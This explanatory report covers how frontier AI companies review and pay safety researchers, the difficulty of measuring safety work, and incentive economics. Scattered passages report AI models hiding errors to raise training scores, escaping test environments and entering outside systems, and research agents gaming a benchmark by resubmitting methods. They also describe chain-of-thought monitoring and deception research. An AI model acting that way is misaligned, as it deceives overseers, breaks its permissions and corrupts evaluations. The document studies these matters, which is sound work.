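# Performance reviews of safety researchers at frontier AI companies

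## Safety research jobs and what a performance review decides

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They employ safety researchers, whose main work is to find, measure or reduce dangers from their employer's own models. Like other staff, these researchers have a performance review once or twice a year that rates their work over the period. Their pay, promotion and sometimes their job depend on that rating.

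Joan Marsh is an invented researcher who works on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks such as writing and running software with little supervision. From February to June she tried a training method meant to stop agents from claiming that a failed software test had passed, but it did not work. In August, reading records of a training run, she noticed that one exercise gave the model a higher score when it hid its errors. A colleague fixed the scoring that week, and no harm came of it. In November she wrote to management that the next model had broken out of its closed test environment in several of her trials, and that the company should hold the launch until a safeguard worked. The launch slipped by three weeks. In January her manager has to propose a rating for the year, in which she released no product and probably published no paper.

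### What safety researchers do

The companies' job advertisements give a fair picture of the work, with the caution that an employer describes there what it hopes for.

Alignment training changes how a model learns so that it does what its users intend and stays within set limits. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training* calls for work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and on adversarial training, which exposes a model to hostile inputs so that it learns to withstand them. The person hired adds new methods to the company's main training process and launches safety improvements in its products. Some of this work also leads to papers. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* advertises a job on a team that publishes results and builds its techniques into released models.

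Interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer trained models and explain which internal computations lead to which behaviour. Anthropic counts this among its core research bets on safety, and nobody can promise a usable explanation by the end of a given year.

Dangerous-capability evaluation produces tests of what a model could do if misused or acting on its own, and findings from those tests. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Misalignment Research* covers a related field, testing for models that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Researchers in that role build demonstrations of how a system could go wrong, then turn them into repeatable tests for deception or power-seeking. OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* makes the researcher personally responsible for the scientific validity of the company's capability tests. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment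 Science* adds pre-release assessments of models and safety cases, which are written arguments that a model's remaining risk is acceptable. It also lists a project in which researchers test the company's own safety techniques by training models to defeat them.

Monitoring produces alerts about what models do during training or use, and fixes based on those alerts. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, staff run monitors on the company's largest training runs. The monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and the team uses what they catch to correct faulty scoring. Marsh's find in August was of this type. OpenAI also monitors agents working inside the company. By its own figures, reported by IT Brief UK, that system checked tens of millions of coding sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate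 severity, many of which staff set off deliberately to test the monitor. No real session reached the highest severity level.

Incident investigation produces an account of what went wrong and a list of changes. In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on an incident during tests of its models' hacking skills. Several models exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, got onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems. The company had checked its understanding with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

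One job often spans several of these. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* combines training, measurement and oversight, and includes building new tests from past incidents. Anthropic wants people who prefer collaborative projects to solo work and who take on needed work outside their job description. This makes sense for research but fits less well with a performance review, which grades one person.

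### How a review cycle runs

*Talent Assessment*, part of the software company GitLab's public staff handbook, describes a full performance review cycle of a kind common in the technology industry. Frontier AI companies have their own variants, which share most of the same parts.

A review cycle starts from the expectations for an employee's job level. Each level has a title, such as "senior" or "staff", and a description of what someone at that level should manage. A company first assigns a level at hiring. In Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, a job posting from 2024, pay depends partly on the candidate's place on "internal performance ladders", which the company determines from experience, education and interviews. After that, the company judges the employee against the expectations for their level. GitLab gives 60 per cent of the weight to the responsibilities of the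 job and 40 per cent to competencies, which include conduct in line with the company's values, so an employee with excellent results and poor working relations can still be marked down.

The next step is the self-assessment, which Ryan Peterman describes in *How promotions and ratings work*, an account of his years in large technology companies, as an exhaustive list of one's impact over the past six to twelve months. Kent Beck, in *Performance review incentives*, advises engineers to take measurements before and after their work so that their manager can tell the story easily. Marsh can do this for a faster testing tool, but for the scoring error she caught in August, she can only show how things stood before, with no damage to compare that with.

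Colleagues then add their view. At Mattermost, another software firm with a public handbook, employees choose three to five peers to review them, and the manager can change the panel, as Mattermost's *Performance reviews* explains. The manager reads everything and proposes a rating. GitLab has three performance grades: "Developing" for someone who does not yet meet all expectations, "Performing" for someone on track, and "Exceeding". Its managers also grade growth potential, the ability and desire to take on larger work, and the two grades together place each employee in one of nine boxes.

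The proposal then goes to calibration, a meeting in which managers compare their proposed ratings and adjust them so that a grade means the same across teams. According to Peterman, this group makes the final decision, so a manager often cannot tell an employee the rating beforehand. GitLab expects about 10 per cent of staff to land in "Developing", 60 to 65 per cent in "Performing" and 25 per cent in "Exceeding". The company says that these figures are not a quota and that calibration does not rank staff against each other. Beck, who worked at Facebook, is sceptical of such assurances. He writes that a manager who brings too many high ratings looks soft, so somebody on a strong team gets marked down. He also thinks a mediocre rating reflects how well the manager presented the work as much as the work itself.

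This meeting matters a good deal for Marsh. GitLab recommends limiting the time spent on each person and giving most of the attention to the top and bottom of the scale. Her manager may have a few minutes to explain to people from other teams why five months on a method that failed were well spent. Peterman advises engineers to be visible to the managers in the room, because it helps when those managers already think well of the work. Marsh is visible to them, but some of them run the product whose launch slipped in November.

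After calibration, GitLab's executives look over the results, analysts check them for unequal treatment of groups, and the pay round begins. In the 2026 cycle, the review period ended in January, managers spoke to their staff at the end of April, and pay changes took effect on May 1. After the assessment closes, employees can dispute a rating with their manager but cannot get it changed.

### Pay, equity and promotion

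Beck suggests that employees need not worry much about a rating if almost nobody gets fired and a top grade brings a 5 per cent raise where a poor one brings 2 per cent. OpenAI offers a base salary of $380,000 to $500,000 for the robustness post, and the March 2026 version of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* gives a range of $350,000 to $500,000. At the bottom of OpenAI's range, Beck's three percentage points come to $11,400 a year before tax, a difference that people on such salaries can live with.

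More money is at stake in bonuses and equity. Both companies offer equity on top of salary, and OpenAI adds performance-related bonuses for eligible staff. Equity normally vests, which means that employees gain ownership of it in portions as long as they stay. *Is Big Tech becoming more cutthroat?* (Gergely Orosz, 2025) mentions that grants to new joiners at large technology companies vested over four years. *Performance Reviews, Compensation and Promotion Cycles*, by the software blogger calvernaz, gives the example of a $100,000 grant that vests over four years, adding $25,000 a year to a salary of $100,000 and a bonus of $15,000. Someone who leaves that job after two years keeps $50,000 of the stock and forfeits the other $50,000. Many companies also give refresh grants, new equity that replaces what has vested, so that departing employees always forfeit some. Refresh grants are not guaranteed,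 and they are among the rewards that a rating affects. The date of a dismissal can therefore matter to a researcher as much as the dismissal itself, particularly when the shares have risen in value since the company granted them.

Promotion follows a related but separate procedure. Peterman describes longer files that cover all of an employee's past work, and a discussion of whether the employee already behaves like someone at the next level. At GitLab, a grade of "Exceeding" does not guarantee a promotion.

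### Improvement plans and at-will employment

An employee whose work falls short may be put on a performance improvement plan, a written programme with goals and a deadline. Intempt, a small software company, uses a single 90-day period with weekly meetings. Its *Performance improvement & separations* requires a specific, measurable gap between actual and expected performance, and concrete goals rather than vague ones such as "show more initiative". These requirements are a sensible protection for the employee, but they are hard to apply to an interpretability researcher, because the manager would have to specify a discovery and the date by which to make it.

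Many employees never get a formal plan. Under GitLab's *Underperformance*, managers begin with coaching and keep a written record that the employee can see. If that does not help, the company often moves straight to dismissal, although local law in some countries may require a plan first. During this process, the employee may miss the annual raise and the refresh grant, and generally cannot transfer to another team. In *On being the employee who “needs improvement”*, the programmer Avdi, drawing on his own admittedly biased experience, suspects that such plans are at worst a ploy to save face before a dismissal.

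American employers mostly hire at will, so either side may end the employment at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. OpenAI's robustness job advertisement describes the role as at-will and lets the company change pay at any time based on individual performance, company results or market conditions. Companies still use coaching notes and 90-day plans, and Beck's explanation is that personnel departments want decisions they can defend against a charge of bias. In *Hell is other people*, a former manager who writes as lcamtuf calls dismissal for performance stressful for managers, legally risky and bad for morale, and argues that fast-growing companies with easy funding have little reason to get rid of mediocre staff. Orosz saw signs in February 2025 that harsh performance management was becoming the norm at the large technology companies. Both views can be right, because funding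 was easier to get in some years than in others. Lcamtuf's description of a growing, well-funded company fits the frontier AI companies fairly well.

### Three grounds for dismissal

Suppose Marsh's company does let her go. The letter could give any of three grounds.

A company that dismisses a safety researcher could cite low performance, misconduct or redundancy. Low performance means her research did not reach the standard for her level. The evidence would be ratings, coaching notes and perhaps a failed improvement plan, built up over months. Misconduct could be sending test results to someone who had no clearance to see them. A single act can be enough, and excellent ratings are no defence. Redundancy means the company is closing her team and no longer needs the post. Her work and behaviour are then officially irrelevant, but an employer that cuts three posts out of ten still has to choose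 the three, and ratings are an obvious way to do it.

Grounds for dismissal overlap more than their definitions suggest. GitLab divides underperformance into a lack of skill and a lack of will, and the second category includes both weak motivation and unprofessional behaviour, which is close to misconduct. Its list of warning signs for managers includes missed deadlines and regular disagreements about the team's goals. A researcher who argues for months that a launch should wait could show the second sign while doing her job well. In several dismissals at AI companies since 2020, employer and employee have disagreed about the real reason.

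### The conflict in the role

OpenAI tells applicants for its misalignment position that their insights "will directly influence OpenAI's product launches". A finding can clear a launch, change the product or delay its release, and a delay costs the company a measurable amount of money. Beck describes the business purpose of a performance review as aligning employees' incentives with those of investors. When a researcher's finding delays a launch, the company that loses money therefore also rates the researcher.

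But a company that releases a dangerous model may lose far more than three weeks of sales, so it has its own reasons to reward researchers who report problems. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* describes mitigating such risks as paramount to the company's ability to keep deploying models safely, and the misalignment team wants people who escalate their tests until something breaks. An employer thinking long-term would rate Marsh highly for November.

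Performance reviews cover a short period, which makes it hard to judge a safety researcher's warning fairly. The warning can make it harder for colleagues to meet their targets that year, while its benefit is an avoided accident that might not have happened even without the warning.

The pressure also varies with the kind of work. Someone in alignment training can make the product safer and better at once, and the companies ask for this: OpenAI wants safety policies enforced "without trading off helpfulness and capabilities", and Anthropic wants one of its alignment-training researchers to improve both capabilities and safety. An interpretability researcher seldom delays anything. Those who test models before release are the most exposed, because their most useful result is often one that stops a launch. Job advertisements don't show whether managers mark them down for it. Much would depend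 on who writes the review and whom they report to. If Marsh's manager reports to the executive responsible for the launch date, that executive has the most to lose from her warning and also has a say in her rating.

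## Why the output of safety research is hard to measure

Even a manager with no stake in the launch date would have trouble rating Marsh's work for the year. A sales manager can count contracts, and the head of a coding product can count users. Most of Marsh's work produced no such number, and the numbers that exist for safety work can rise for reasons that have little to do with safety.

### Accidents that did not happen

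In August, Marsh caught a scoring error that was teaching a model to hide its mistakes. To judge how much that mattered, her manager would have to know how the model would have behaved after three more months of faulty training, and nobody trained that version. A later test might have caught the problem anyway, or a customer might have lost data.

The accident record doesn't help much, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a launch carries a 4 per cent chance of a serious accident, and a safeguard of Marsh's cuts it to 2 per cent. That would be excellent work, but the launch would probably go well with or without the safeguard. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, a company would need over 1,100 launches with the safeguard and as many without it, far more than any company makes, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5 per cent significance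 level.

Near misses are more frequent than accidents, and a company can count them, but the count is hard to interpret. If OpenAI's internal monitor raised half as many alerts next year, the models might be behaving better, or they might be misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't detect. A researcher who improves the monitor will probably increase the number of alerts.

### Late results and failed attempts

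A researcher might spend 2026 learning to detect deception from a model's internal computations. The method might become useful only in 2029, when models deceive so well that people can't detect it by reading their answers. The company would have decided the researcher's 2026 bonus long before then.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic published in August, gives two further reasons for delay. Some failures are too minor in current models for anyone to have built a test for them, but could become dangerous in more capable ones. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers need many long runs to observe them reliably. Chen and colleagues expect feedback to come more easily in capabilities work. In a calibration meeting, a safety researcher may therefore be compared with colleagues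 who already have their results.

Marsh's training method had no such delay. She worked on it from February to June and found that it did not work. A careful test of a bad idea has some value, because her colleagues don't have to repeat it. But on a self-assessment it looks much like five months of poor work, because neither produces a working method. Her manager could tell the two apart by asking how well she designed the test and whether she stopped at a sensible point, but that requires a close reading by someone who understands the work.

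Competent people often fail at this kind of research. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on how to fix seven kinds of misbehaviour in small models. For three of the seven, none of the researchers' ideas both improved the model's safety score and passed a check that its general abilities had not suffered.

### Joint work

Marsh noticed the scoring error and a colleague fixed it. If either had been absent, the error would have stayed, so each can honestly claim the whole result. A company that measures people's work by what would have happened without them would therefore count the same correction twice. A manager can split the credit equally, but the facts don't support that split over any other.

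The output of safety research is even harder to measure on larger projects. A pre-release assessment may depend on one person's test, another's infrastructure and a third person's hunch about where to look. The hunch may have mattered most, but it probably doesn't appear in any record used in the calibration meeting.

### Secrecy and limits on publication

In academia, outside scrutiny partly solves these problems. Outsiders referee scientists' papers, and other groups build on the results or ignore them, so a head of department can rely on the judgement of people with no stake in the appointment. Safety researchers at frontier AI companies often lack this check because their work stays inside the company. Sometimes the company has a good reason to withhold it, because a detailed test of whether a model can break into computer networks is also a guide to breaking into them. In other cases,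 the company withholds work for commercial reasons.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish research. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two people told the newspaper that researchers often had to convince several staff members before they could publish. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's.

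These are the scientists' accounts. Researchers at Zeki, which collects data on where AI staff move, told Fortune (2026) that the tighter rules coincided with DeepMind becoming less able to attract and keep staff. They said the rules may have removed one of its main attractions for people who want to do research. A quarter of those who left in the preceding 12 months went to Anthropic. The timing alone doesn't show that the rules made them leave, since rival companies were bidding hard for the same people.

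OpenAI faced a similar complaint in December 2025, this time about its economic research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* cites a Wired report that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over this. One of them, the data scientist Tom Cunningham, moved to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He saw a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, a summary of the Wired article. When Miles Brundage, the former head of policy research, left in October 2024, he said he had found it difficult to publish on all the subjects he cared about, as eWeek's *OpenAI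 Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports.

OpenAI responded that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research. There is also some evidence that the company does not suppress every awkward finding. In August 2026 it published a study of AI in business which, as another Fortune article (2026) pointed out, found no correlation between a firm's AI use and its revenue per employee. The study also included a graph showing that business use of OpenAI's products stayed flat from about October to December 2025.

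The OpenAI dispute concerned economics and the DeepMind rules covered generative AI in general, so neither report shows how often a company blocks a safety paper. But where staff need permission to publish, a performance review that counts papers partly measures who got permission, even if the company acts in good faith. An interpretability researcher with harmless results may have three published papers, while Marsh's report on a model that escaped its test environment stays on an internal server.

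### Safety scores that rise with capability

Managers have one measure that seems suitable, which is how the company's models score on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). If the new model scores higher than the old one, the people who worked on its safety seem to deserve some credit.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether such scores measure safety separately from general ability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to combine each model's 12 results into the single score that best accounts for how the models differ. This capability score captured about 71 per cent of the variation. Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety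 ranking matched the capability ranking, from –100 per cent for opposite orders to 100 per cent for identical ones.

MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers in conversation match human preferences, had a correlation with capability of 78.7 per cent. For Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous models, the figure was 62.1 per cent. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5 per cent on average, so these two alignment benchmarks tracked general ability about as closely as another ability test would. The computing power spent on training predicted the scores about as well as capability did. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

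A gain on a safety benchmark can still be real when scores correlate highly with general capability. A more capable model may well misread its instructions less often, which benefits its users. But it is hard to credit the safety team with the gain, because the score would have risen without their work.

The models in that study are now old, but the problem has a fairly simple remedy in principle, which is to compare a model with itself. Chen and colleagues do this in their 2026 study. They test a model, train it with the proposed safety method, and test it again. The result is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closes:

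share closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

One approach measures how much of the gap to a perfect benchmark score a method closes. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap. The approach combines results from several benchmarks using the geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. It also rules out any method that clearly damages the model's general abilities. A company could judge alignment training this way, but the approach works less well for judging a researcher like Marsh, whose best finding of the year was a problem that no benchmark covered.

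### AI tools and countable output

Safety researchers write a lot of software, so companies can count things like pull requests, which are bundles of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and merge into the shared code. Such counts were never a good measure of research, and AI coding tools have made them worse.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records on 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Part of that increase came from company-wide changes. When the researchers compared each developer with coworkers in the same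 month, AI use was associated with a 1.46-fold increase.

The engineers do not appear to have gamed the target. If they had split their work into smaller pieces, the typical pull request would have shrunk, but it grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. He and colleagues note that their checks are evidence against gaming but do not show that the additional code had any value.

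Code reviewers' workload grew, with each handling about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed dropped from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while automated review spread to 84 per cent. Colleagues did not have to undo merged changes more often, which is reassuring about sudden failures but does not rule out slower damage. The company's chosen measure did not reflect any of this, and an engineer who spent a day reading a colleague's code properly would have scored lower on it than one who approved everything without comment.

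This was an ordinary business software company with unlimited AI budgets and enthusiastic management. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) has figures from closer to the frontier, covering code repositories at 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the study period, 17 per cent of pull requests contained traceable AI work. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the requests without such traces, and the rate for AI-assisted requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few very active accounts may account for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for both kinds of request.

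Writing more code also doesn't produce a matching increase in finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied over 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Adopting every generation of tools up to autonomous agents was associated with 180 per cent more commits (individual saved changes), but only 50 per cent more projects per developer and 30 per cent more releases of finished software. On four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains at later stages to steps that still need people, such as review. Their data leave out software that companies build for internal use, which is most of what safety researchers write, so the exact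 percentages may not apply to them.

With an AI tool, a safety researcher could produce a hundred automated tests for deception in an afternoon, but it would take much longer to find out whether any of them would catch a deceptive model.

### Automated researchers against 28 humans

AI systems can now do part of the research themselves, at least where a benchmark defines success. Chen and colleagues had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again. On deception, the best method from one such run closed 82 per cent of the gap to a perfect score.

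The human comparison used the 28 researchers already mentioned, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had each published on at least one of the problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers tackled, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human.

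Anthropic itself advises against reading the comparison between agents and human researchers as a direct contest, because only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' reported score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so lucky measurements push it upwards. In the company's summary, the agents close 85 per cent of the deception gap and the humans 20 per cent, but the first figure averages the best method from each run, while the second averages all six human ideas. The agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at frontier companies might have done better with stronger incentives and more time.

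In an earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The agents outperformed human researchers on the chosen measure, but according to The Decoder, the gains vanished in production. The methods in the August study held up better. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Still, 39 of the 1,601 attempts broke the rules, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

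If agents can raise a benchmark score for a few dollars an hour, a company will likely need human researchers less for that work and more for choosing benchmarks, noticing failures that no benchmark measures, and questioning results that look too good. Performance ratings based heavily on benchmark gains would then reward the work that agents do most cheaply.

### Paying for one task out of two

A company that rewards only the work it can measure may lead employees to neglect the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when this happens. In their example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

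Suppose Marsh divides her effort between two tasks. Task 1 is building automated tests, which the company can count. Task 2 is reading training records for problems that nobody expected, which it cannot measure at all. The model uses these quantities:

- t₁ and t₂ are her efforts on the two tasks.
- B(t₁, t₂) is the benefit to the company. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on building tests and on reading records.
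- C(t₁, t₂) is the cost of the effort to Marsh herself, in tiredness and lost time. C₁ and C₂ are the costs of a little more effort on each task.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which those extra costs rise as she does more of the same task.
- C₁₂ is the rate at which more test-building makes record-reading more costly to her. It is positive when the tasks compete for her time and attention.
- x = t₁ + ε is what the company counts, where ε is luck with an average of zero and a variance of σ².
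- r is her dislike of risk.

Her pay is αx + β, where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus rate on measured output x. Because part of the bonus depends on luck, it is worth less to her than its average amount, by ½rα²σ² in this model. Her pay net of effort is therefore worth αt₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ² to her.

Marsh works on each task until a little more effort costs her as much as it earns. For building tests that means C₁ = α. Reading records earns no bonus, so C₂ = 0. Now suppose the company raises α slightly. Differentiating the two conditions, and writing D for C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, gives her response:

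dt₁/dα = 1/D and dt₂/dα = −(C₁₂/C₂₂)/D

She builds more tests and, if C₁₂ is positive, reads fewer records.

The best bonus rate maximises what the company and Marsh gain together, B − C − ½rα²σ². The salary β drops out because it only moves money from one to the other. Setting the derivative to zero, with C₁ = α and C₂ = 0, gives

(B₁ − α)/D − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂)/D − rσ²α = 0

and solving for α yields Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula:

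α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The numerator is the value of more test-building minus the value of the record-reading it displaces. The denominator lowers the bonus further when the count is noisy or Marsh dislikes risk.

The table shows the size of the effect for different strengths of competition between the tasks, with B₁, B₂, C₁₁, C₂₂ and r all set to 1. The middle column is for a noisy count (σ² = 1), and the right-hand column is for a perfect one (σ² = 0).

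| C₁₂ | Best bonus rate, noisy count | Best bonus rate, perfect count |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (tasks help each other) | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 0 (tasks are independent) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 (tasks compete strongly) | 0.08 | 0.10 |

When the tasks compete strongly, measuring the countable task more precisely does little to fix a bonus scheme that distorts people's work. As the right-hand column shows, removing all the noise at 0.9 raises the best rate only from 0.08 to 0.10, because the problem comes from the task that the company does not measure.

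If the flood of AI-written code halves the value of an additional test, so that B₁ is 0.5, and C₁₂ stays at 0.5, the best bonus falls to zero. It also falls to zero if B₁ stays at 1 and reading records is worth twice as much as building tests. If the gap widens further, the formula gives a negative rate, which would mean paying Marsh to build fewer tests.

All this depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's explicit assumption that people put some effort into the unmeasured task without extra pay. They suppose that a worker may enjoy working up to some limit and need a reward only for effort beyond it. If Marsh read training records only when paid to, a smaller bonus for tests would not bring her back to them, and the formula would not apply. The assumption seems reasonable for safety researchers, since many could earn as much on product teams. It is less likely to hold for someone who is exhausted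 or convinced that nobody reads the reports.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that under stronger assumptions the best bonus is zero. They assume that a worker can move effort freely between tasks and that the result is worthless without the unmeasured task. A fixed wage is then best even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom also warn against rewarding individual projects where contributions to a team are hard to assess, because people shift their attention to the work that carries their name.

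One of their proposals is to put the measurable tasks into one job with strong incentives and the unmeasurable ones into another with steady pay. A safety team might then have engineers who build test infrastructure to agreed targets, and investigators on a flat salary. But the companies' job advertisements mostly combine training, testing and oversight in one role. The companies may have good reasons for this, as the person who builds a test often knows best where it will fail. In that case, work on one task makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative in the model), and a stronger bonus does less harm.

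A performance rating also covers more than a count of outputs. A good manager sees some of the unmeasured work, though with the errors that affect all human ratings, so the assumption that nobody can measure it at all is too strong. The model fits best where a review relies heavily on numbers.

### Rewarding long-run results

A flat salary prevents distortion, but it doesn't reward anybody for attempting something difficult. In 2011, the economist Gustavo Manso argued instead for tolerating early failure and paying well for long-term success.

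The timing of a review can affect which research gets done. Suppose a researcher can either apply a known method that yields one unit of value every year, or spend the first year on a new idea that has a 30 per cent chance of working. If the idea works, it yields three units in every later year. If it fails, she returns to the known method. Over five years, the known method yields 5 units, while the new idea yields nothing in the first year and an average of 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 4 = 6.4 units over the next four, so the company should want her to try it. But at the first annual review she will have no output to show whether or not the idea worked, and there is a 70 per cent chance that it will have failed. If she would lose her bonus or her job over a poor rating at that point, she will sensibly stay with the known method.

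Evidence from biology supports the same conclusion. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding life scientists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, tolerates early failure, while grants from the National Institutes of Health had short review cycles, predefined deliverables and little forgiveness at renewal. The sample contained 73 scientists whom the institute began to support between 1993 and 1995, according to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), and the researchers tracked their work through 2006.

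The institute picks people who are already doing well, so simply comparing them with other scientists would overstate the effect of its funding. Azoulay and colleagues therefore weighted a control group of government-funded scientists to resemble the institute's appointees in their earlier achievements, and compared how each group's output changed over time. The institute's scientists went on to produce high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved into new areas. But weighting can only correct for recorded differences. If the institute's selectors spotted promise that didn't show in publication lists, some of the advantage came from whom they selected and would have appeared under either kind of funding.

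Safety researchers are harder to evaluate than the biologists, who published work that other scientists cited, so that after a decade it was fairly clear whose early failures had led somewhere. When a company keeps much of its safety research secret, outside scientists can't judge that work at the time or years later. Equity that vests over four years does reward patience, but its value depends on how the whole company does, so it pays the same to a researcher whose idea worked as to one who merely stayed.

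## How AI companies set expectations and assign ratings

Nobody can count safety work reliably, so a company has to decide what its managers should look at instead. There is a good deal of public information about how Google and Meta rate their staff in general, much of it from leaked memos. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have disclosed very little. None of the five appears to have published criteria for rating safety researchers, and their research leads don't seem to have described any in interviews.

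### Google

In May 2022 Google replaced its twice-yearly reviews with a system called Googler Reviews and Development, or GRAD. Some employees had been demanding an end to the old reviews, according to Fortune (2022). Google says staff are now rated once a year and check in with their manager in between, while promotions still happen twice a year.

*Google to Cut Bonuses for Underperforming Staff Under New Rewards Framework* (Jackson, 2025) lists the five ratings on Google's scale: Not Enough Impact, Moderate Impact, Significant Impact, Outstanding Impact and Transformative Impact. Each rating has its own multiplier for bonus and equity. Moderate Impact is a poor rating, for someone who "was not consistently at the level/standards expected", according to Entrepreneur. Transformative Impact, the top rating, is for people who "achieved the near-impossible", according to a CNBC report quoted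 in TechRadar's *Google is overhauling its employee performance systems*.

*Google, Meta, Salesforce, and more get tough on employee evaluations* (McGlauflin, 2023) reports that Google expected 6 per cent of staff to fall in the low category that puts them at risk of corrective action, up from 2 per cent under the old system. It expected 22 per cent to reach the top two ratings, down from 27 per cent. The 6 per cent came to roughly 10,000 people, according to Victor's *10,000 Google Employees Could Be Rated as Low Performers*. Managers must hold a "support check-in" before giving either of the bottom two ratings, and Entrepreneur reported that they had a minimum number of these to conduct. In the first year, some warnings came very late. According to Recruiting News Network, one employee asked how feedback could help with two weeks left to correct course, and Google's personnel chief, Fiona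 Cicconi, conceded that the timing was "not ideal". An interpretability researcher could rarely change the outcome of a year's work in two weeks.

In 2025 Google shifted more pay to its top performers. John Casey, a Google vice president, told staff that leaders could give more "Outstanding" ratings and that managers would have a larger discretionary budget for the best people within "Significant". HR Grapevine (2025) reported that the company paid for this by slightly reducing the multipliers for "Significant" and "Moderate". The 22 per cent figure is therefore probably out of date, and Google has not published a new one.

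GRAD also moved most promotion decisions from a group of managers and peers to management, according to Ryan, in *Google rethinks employee reviews and promotions process*. A researcher whose manager doubts her work has lost a possible second opinion. Google's public description of GRAD does not cover who settles a disputed rating or how calibration works. It is also not public whether Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, expects the same distribution of ratings among its safety researchers.

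### Meta

Meta announced a new performance review system called Checkpoint in January 2026. It has four ratings and an extra award for a few people, and each rating and the award has its own bonus multiplier. The shares and multipliers below are from the company memo described in Mediaweek's *Meta revamps reviews with bigger bonuses for top staff* (2026). The last column assumes a researcher with a target bonus of $60,000 a year.

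| Rating | Expected share of staff | Bonus multiplier | Bonus on a $60,000 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Award | a small number | 300% | $180,000 |
| Outstanding | about 20% | 200% | $120,000 |
| Excellent | about 70% | 115% | $69,000 |
| Needs Improvement | about 7% | 50% | $30,000 |
| Not Meeting Expectations | about 3% | 0% | $0 |

*Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (Angelo, 2026) loosely describes the multipliers as shares of pay, which would make the bonuses several times larger. Even on the correct reading, moving from "Excellent" to "Outstanding" is worth $51,000 in this example, far more than the few percentage points of salary that Beck thought employees could ignore.

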